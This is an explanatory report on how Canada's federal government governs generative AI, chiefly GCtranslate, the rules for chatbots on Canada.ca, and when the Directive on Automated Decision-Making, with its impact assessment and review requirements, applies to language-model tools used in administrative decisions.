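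GCtranslate, a translation tool developed by the government's Translation Bureau, can handle more sensitive material, up to Protected B. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, institutions should make it their default AI tool for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review high-impact texts, such as those for the public or ministers. Institutions have 90 days from receiving the tool to confirm to TBS that they have implemented the notice, and TBS will reassess the requirement within two years.

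The first phase of the GCtranslate rollout began on 29 April 2026 and covers 43 institutions with about 270,000 users. The Government of Canada expects to finish the full rollout by April 2027, so the title of its June 2026 news release, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*, is somewhat premature.

Some departments have built their own chatbots. Shared Services Canada has been piloting CANChat, which stores its data in Canada and does not use prompts for training. At Employment and Social Development Canada, more than 13,000 employees sent over 2 million prompts to EVA Chat in its first year. That is about 150 prompts each, or three a week, which suggests the average user found it useful but didn't depend on it.

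Departments are also testing AI on more sensitive work. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, National Defence, Transport Canada and the procurement department have explored tools that help redact records requested under access-to-information law. TBS has not adopted any such tools itself, and it says that professionals review every file.

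### AI help on Canada.ca

A public chatbot is one of TBS's examples of higher-risk use, and the government has written more detailed rules for chatbots on Canada.ca, its main website. Under its *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca*, most teams should use a shared service called AI Answers instead of building a chatbot. AI Answers responds using information already on government websites, and the government expects to launch it in the 2026–27 fiscal year. Teams may still need a separate application for some specific topics.

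Such an application should:

- tell users that they are dealing with an AI
- avoid human names, and words such as "chat" or "now" that imply a person is replying live
- cite its sources and warn about possible mistakes
- collect as little personal information as possible, or block it completely
- open in a new browser window instead of a chat panel

In its blog post on the guidance, the Government of Canada adds that teams should measure success by whether users solved their problem and whether experts judge the answers accurate, not by the number of users.

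Because of the rule on names, the generative AI guide's suggestion to vary the gender of virtual assistants is largely irrelevant on Canada.ca. Some federal chatbots don't fit the new rules, such as Eva, Global Affairs Canada's first public chatbot, and the agriculture department's AgPal Chat. Both serve specialist audiences, and the Canada.ca guidance may not apply to them.

### The AI strategy and a misreported ban

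Since March 2025, the AI strategy for the federal public service has encouraged departments to use AI more. Its "think AI" approach requires each department to identify three areas with problems that AI could help solve, and to consider AI before defaulting to traditional IT or staffing solutions. The strategy also says departments shouldn't adopt AI "at all costs". Still, managers who have to find three uses for AI may feel more pressure to use it than those who have only read TBS's reminder that AI isn't always the best choice.

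In the strategy's full text, the Government of Canada reports that participants in its consultations opposed using AI to hire people, decide criminal cases, determine who receives social services, carry out mass surveillance or make policy decisions without human input. CKPGToday's *Canadian AI plan* (2026), a local news report from Prince George, British Columbia, mistakenly attributed the first three of these views to officials. The government promised only to identify the AI capabilities "that it will not pursue", and its update on the strategy's first year doesn't name any.

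The strategy also led to the AI Register, which the Government of Canada still labels a "minimum viable product", or basic first release. Between January and March 2026, TBS consulted the public on how to improve it. The register can show which systems departments have, but not how employees use them. The strategy's plan for the register also excludes AI embedded in commercial products, so an assistant built into office software might not appear.

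### Do employees follow the advice?

TBS does not appear to have published an evaluation of the guide, and there seems to be no federal audit of whether employees comply with it. Departments' internal audits or the Privacy Commissioner's findings may contain some evidence.

The consultancy KPMG (2025) surveyed 349 public servants in July and August 2025 and found that 48% used AI tools for work. Half of these people used only public tools, 33% used only tools from their employer, and 17% used both. This means about a third of all respondents used public tools at work. Respondents who used AI did so mostly to summarize, draft, research and brainstorm, all of which TBS permits.

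These figures are weak evidence about the federal government. Only 41% of respondents worked for it, the survey targeted leaders and senior professionals, and some were KPMG's clients. KPMG also sells advice on adopting AI. More importantly, using a public tool doesn't break TBS's rules. In January 2026 the Government of Canada encouraged departments that lack AI skills to experiment with free online tools. Compliance depends on the information employees enter, which KPMG did not report.

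The KPMG survey suggests that training is a problem. In it, 60% of respondents said their employer offered no training in data literacy, and 85% rated AI literacy among public servants as low. More than 31,000 federal employees registered for introductory AI courses in the first year of the strategy, which is a good start but only about 11% as many people as were in the first phase of GCtranslate.

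Ontario has gone further in checking its own civil service. In the spring, the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario published *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which found thousands of civil servants using unsafe AI websites, according to CP24 (2026). Those employees work under different rules, so the finding is weak evidence about compliance with the federal guide. But it shows that an auditor can investigate the question, and a federal audit could also check whether employees had entered personal information.

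Unions have focused more on jobs. Sean O'Reilly, president of the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, told The Hill Times that AI is here to stay and should augment public servants' work. TBS takes the same position in the guide. However, Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, reported in November that the government would spend $1 billion on adopting AI while remaining on pace to shrink the public service by 10% by 2029. With fewer colleagues and more AI, employees may find it harder to make time for the checking TBS expects.

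## When does the Directive on Automated Decision-Making apply to generative AI?

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a federal department uses a system to make or inform an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final decision. If a language model summarizes a client's file and an officer reads the summary before approving or refusing a benefit, TBS counts the decision as partly automated. The generative AI guide places research, brainstorming and drafting routine correspondence outside the directive, though other laws and policies still apply.

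### The five scope tests

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system falls under the directive only if it meets all five of these tests:

1. A department uses it. "Department" here means one of about 97 institutions listed in the Financial Administration Act.
2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
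3. It plays a part in an administrative decision, at any stage.
4. It replaces or assists human judgment.
5. It is in production, which means that it affects real clients.

Clients include businesses, people outside Canada and federal employees, so hiring decisions count. So does a decision to investigate someone's conduct.

The test of judgment has little to do with how advanced the technology is. A simple set of rules can be in scope if officials wrote them from their own experience and discretion. Software that applies a regulation's age limit is out of scope because this takes no judgment. A language model that works on a client's file will almost always meet the test, since choosing what matters in a file takes judgment.

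TBS gives examples on both sides of the line, and several of them pair up well:

| In scope | Out of scope | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of client information for an officer who determines eligibility | Summary of an unclassified news article for a team | Only the client summary informs a decision about someone |
| Chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | Chatbot that directs clients to government websites | The officers' chatbot influences a decision; the clients' chatbot helps people find information |
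| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria set by the machine | Sorting applications by age or province, using rules set by legislation | The legislated rules leave no room for judgment |
| Screening résumés to choose whom to interview | Checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field | Checking fields is clerical |

Many public chatbots fall between the two in the table. Suppose one asks a client about her income and tells her she probably doesn't qualify for a benefit. She may never apply because of that answer, even though no official has made a decision. The directive also covers a "related assessment about a client", and this looks like one. A department planning such a chatbot should ask its lawyers, as TBS advises whenever it is unclear whether a decision is administrative.

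An officer acting alone could also trigger the directive by asking a general-purpose assistant to summarize a client's file. The directive assigns its duties to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program, and an individual officer cannot carry them out. Officers therefore should not use an assistant this way unless their department has taken it through the process below.

### Summarizing benefit applications

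Suppose a department wants a language model to summarize benefit applications so officers can process them faster. If the department is on the list and is buying the model now, the project meets the first two tests. Granting or refusing a benefit is an administrative decision, and the summary assists the officer's judgment. The system is in production as soon as an officer uses a summary to decide a real application, even in a small pilot. A trial on sample data would be out of scope.

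If the department instead added the model to a case management system it has run since 2015, the directive would probably apply to that system too, because TBS treats an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities as a significant modification.

The department then has to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. It does so at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and it publishes the final results in English and French. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* divides the risk questions as follows:

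| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Impact and data account for 63% of the possible points, and the algorithm for 9%, so the department's score will depend much more on how much the benefit matters to applicants and what their files contain than on its choice of a language model over simpler software.

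The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level III (high): 51% to 75%
- Level IV (very high): 76% or more

A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its risk score. If the benefit project scored 90 risk points, or 53%, it would be at Level III. The deduction would lower its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and move it to Level II. A project with 110 points would stay at Level III even with the deduction.

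The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which works badly for generative AI. On a risk question, that option is the least risky answer, so a department that knows little about its supplier's model could get a lower risk score than one that has found the model's flaws. Unknown answers also lower the department's mitigation score, but this offsets the effect only if the department would otherwise have earned a deduction from its risk score.

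### What each level requires

The impact level determines how much the department has to do.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | Notice also directs clients to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General description of the system on a departmental website | Also an individual explanation if the client is refused a benefit or service, or faces regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
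| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Final decision | System may make it | System may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The rows on notice, explanation and approval come from the draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and the final wording may differ. The 2023 text did not require departments to give notice at Level I or to get approval at Level I or II.

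For the benefit project, notice means telling applicants beforehand that an automated system will assist with the decision. If the officer refuses a claim, the applicant should get an explanation of the main factors and of how the officer used the summary.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for peer review and choosing reviewers from outside the department. The reviewers first check whether the answers in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) support the impact level. If the AIA needs updating, they should wait until the department has dealt with the discrepancies before continuing. This is a useful check on wrong or missing answers, but a project wrongly scored as Level I never gets a review.

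An officer already makes the final decision on each claim, so the project seems to meet the rule on human decisions at any level. But at Levels III and IV, the 2024 draft also requires people to review the system's output for accuracy, so officers would have to open the application as well as the summary.

At every level, the department has to consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test the system before launch, monitor its results, and tell clients how they can challenge a decision.

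### What changed in June 2025

TBS reviews the directive every two years. According to Macdonald, it completed the fourth review and published the resulting amendments in June 2025. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, a French-language legal article, cites the amended text clause by clause. Comparing those citations with the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* shows several changes:

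- Departments must test for factors that could infringe human rights and freedoms, as well as for bias, and must monitor compliance with human rights obligations.
- They must approve the AIA before publishing it.
- They must confirm that the data used to train a system is relevant, accurate and up to date. The 2023 text referred only to data collected for the system or used by it.
- The directive now expressly excludes systems used only for research and experimentation.
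- It no longer defines AI.

The generative AI guide still attributes the "biological brainpower" definition of AI to the directive. The current definition is in the Policy on Service and Digital, which uses wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The change makes little difference to what the directive covers, because the directive applies to any technology that assists or replaces judgment.

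Other proposals from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) were probably adopted as well. One was for the assistant deputy minister to send TBS a compliance summary before the system goes into production. Consistent with this, the current AIA page refers to a second reporting clause that the 2023 text did not have. Another was to extend the directive to the Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, whom the 2023 text excluded. The scope guide no longer lists them among the excluded bodies.

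TBS also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, including emotion recognition and scoring people on their social behaviour. It planned to put the list in the Directive on Service and Digital rather than the Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

### Why TBS doubts that generative AI suits these decisions

TBS does not forbid departments to use generative AI in administrative decisions, but it warns in the guide that the technology "may not be suited" to them. Its reason is that the design of generative models can limit an institution's ability to ensure that decisions are transparent, accountable and fair.

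The most obvious difficulty is explaining decisions. In the 2024 draft, TBS suggested describing a decision tree or the weight the system gave to certain factors, which a conventional scoring system can provide. A language model produces its answer through a very large number of calculations, and usually nobody can trace the answer back to a few factors. The model will give reasons if asked, but they may not reflect how it reached the answer. This matters for procedural fairness, the legal duty to treat people fairly when deciding their cases, because an applicant can't effectively challenge a refusal without knowing the real reasons for it.

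Language models can also give different answers to the same request, which makes it harder to meet the directive's objective of consistent decisions. A model might mention a doctor's letter in one applicant's summary and leave out a similar letter in another's. Two applicants in the same situation could then get different results, and neither they nor the officers would know why.

Two more requirements, which TBS doesn't mention in its warning, look hard to meet for a department that licenses a commercial model. The department must confirm the quality of the training data, which is hardly possible for a model trained on much of the Internet. Read literally, the 2025 amendment may have made the directive harder to satisfy with generative AI than it was when TBS wrote the guide. TBS could solve this by limiting the requirement to data that a department uses to adapt a model. The department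 must also keep the right to access and test proprietary components, for example for an audit or a court case, and to let outside parties examine them. A large AI company may not agree to those terms.

Summaries are easier to defend than recommendations, since officers can check a summary against the file and give their own reasons. But Mabkhout points out that the directive does not address how to reduce automation bias when a system plays an important role in a decision. The directive requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but that person may still defer to the system.

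Suppliers may also forbid such uses. According to the guide, OpenAI's terms rule out using its models for decisions about public assistance, credit, employment, migration and law enforcement, among other areas. The guide also quotes Google's ban on "automated decisions" that affect people's rights or well-being. Under this wording, OpenAI's terms could rule out the benefit project, while Google's might allow it because an officer makes the decision.

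These quotations appear in the February 2024 version of the guide, and suppliers often revise their terms, so departments should not rely on them now. A department should read the current terms and its own contract, which may differ from the supplier's public terms. This is one reason the early legal consultation is worthwhile.

### Enforcement

The generative AI guide has no penalties of its own. The 2023 text of the directive had a section on consequences that let the Treasury Board take any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. In the fourth review, TBS proposed deleting this section because the Policy on Service and Digital already covered the matter. The deletion seems to have gone ahead, since the section on who must comply has moved from ninth to eighth. Departments should still face the same consequences under the policy.

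Mabkhout describes the Treasury Board's control over funding as a powerful lever, because agencies need its approval to fund their operations. Within a department, the responsible assistant deputy minister would probably be the only person held accountable, and only if someone chose to act.

Mabkhout notes that the directive gives people affected by a decision no specific remedy and that courts treat breaches of such instruments as internal matters. An applicant whose claim failed because of a bad summary could still ask a court to review the refusal, for instance as unreasonable, but the department's failure to complete an AIA would probably not be enough by itself.

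Some evidence suggests that compliance is weak. Mabkhout counted only 32 published AIAs, compared with more than 400 systems in the federal AI Register. The ratio, about 8%, is not a compliance rate, because the register includes systems that are still under study and many that have nothing to do with administrative decisions. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many registered systems fall under the directive, which nobody seems to have published. TBS could add this information to the register.

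### Systems and bodies outside the directive

The largest gap in the directive's coverage is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which assesses taxes and pays benefits to millions of people. The law that created the agency exempts it. If it used a language model to summarize benefit files, it would not have to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment that a department would need for the same project. Invest in Canada, which promotes foreign investment, is also exempt. The directive covers National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces, because they are not a "department". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat encourages exempt bodies to follow the requirements voluntarily.

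National security systems are exempt under the Policy on Service and Digital. The Government of Canada still asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to meet every requirement they can without harming national security. For example, a department might withhold sensitive details from the public but still test for bias. TBS describes its direction in this area as "evolving".

The exemption for research and testing is easier to justify because it lets departments try out a model before they do the paperwork and ends once the results affect real clients. Systems from before April 2020 are also exempt until a department significantly modifies them, but few if any will use today's generative AI.

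A department that is covered but can't meet a requirement can request an exception. The assistant deputy minister and the departmental chief information officer first approve the request, which then goes to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board.

### Calls for stronger safeguards

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a non-profit, wanted TBS to go much further. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AIGS Canada compared its proposed safeguards to those in nuclear power and aviation.

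The 2025 amendments met only a small part of this. Monitoring now has to cover human rights, but departments do it on a schedule, not continuously. The 2023 text already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The closest thing to a safety case is the summary that assistant deputy ministers were to send TBS, which would describe how a system meets the directive but would not show with evidence that the system is safe. The 2024 draft did not cover scenario planning, and it removed a requirement for business continuity plans because TBS considered them redundant with its security policy.

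Safeguards as strict as those for nuclear power would be excessive for a tool that summarizes small-grant applications. They make more sense at Level IV, where a decision may be irreversible and the Treasury Board has to approve the system. A safety case would give ministers better evidence for that approval than a questionnaire score and two expert reports.
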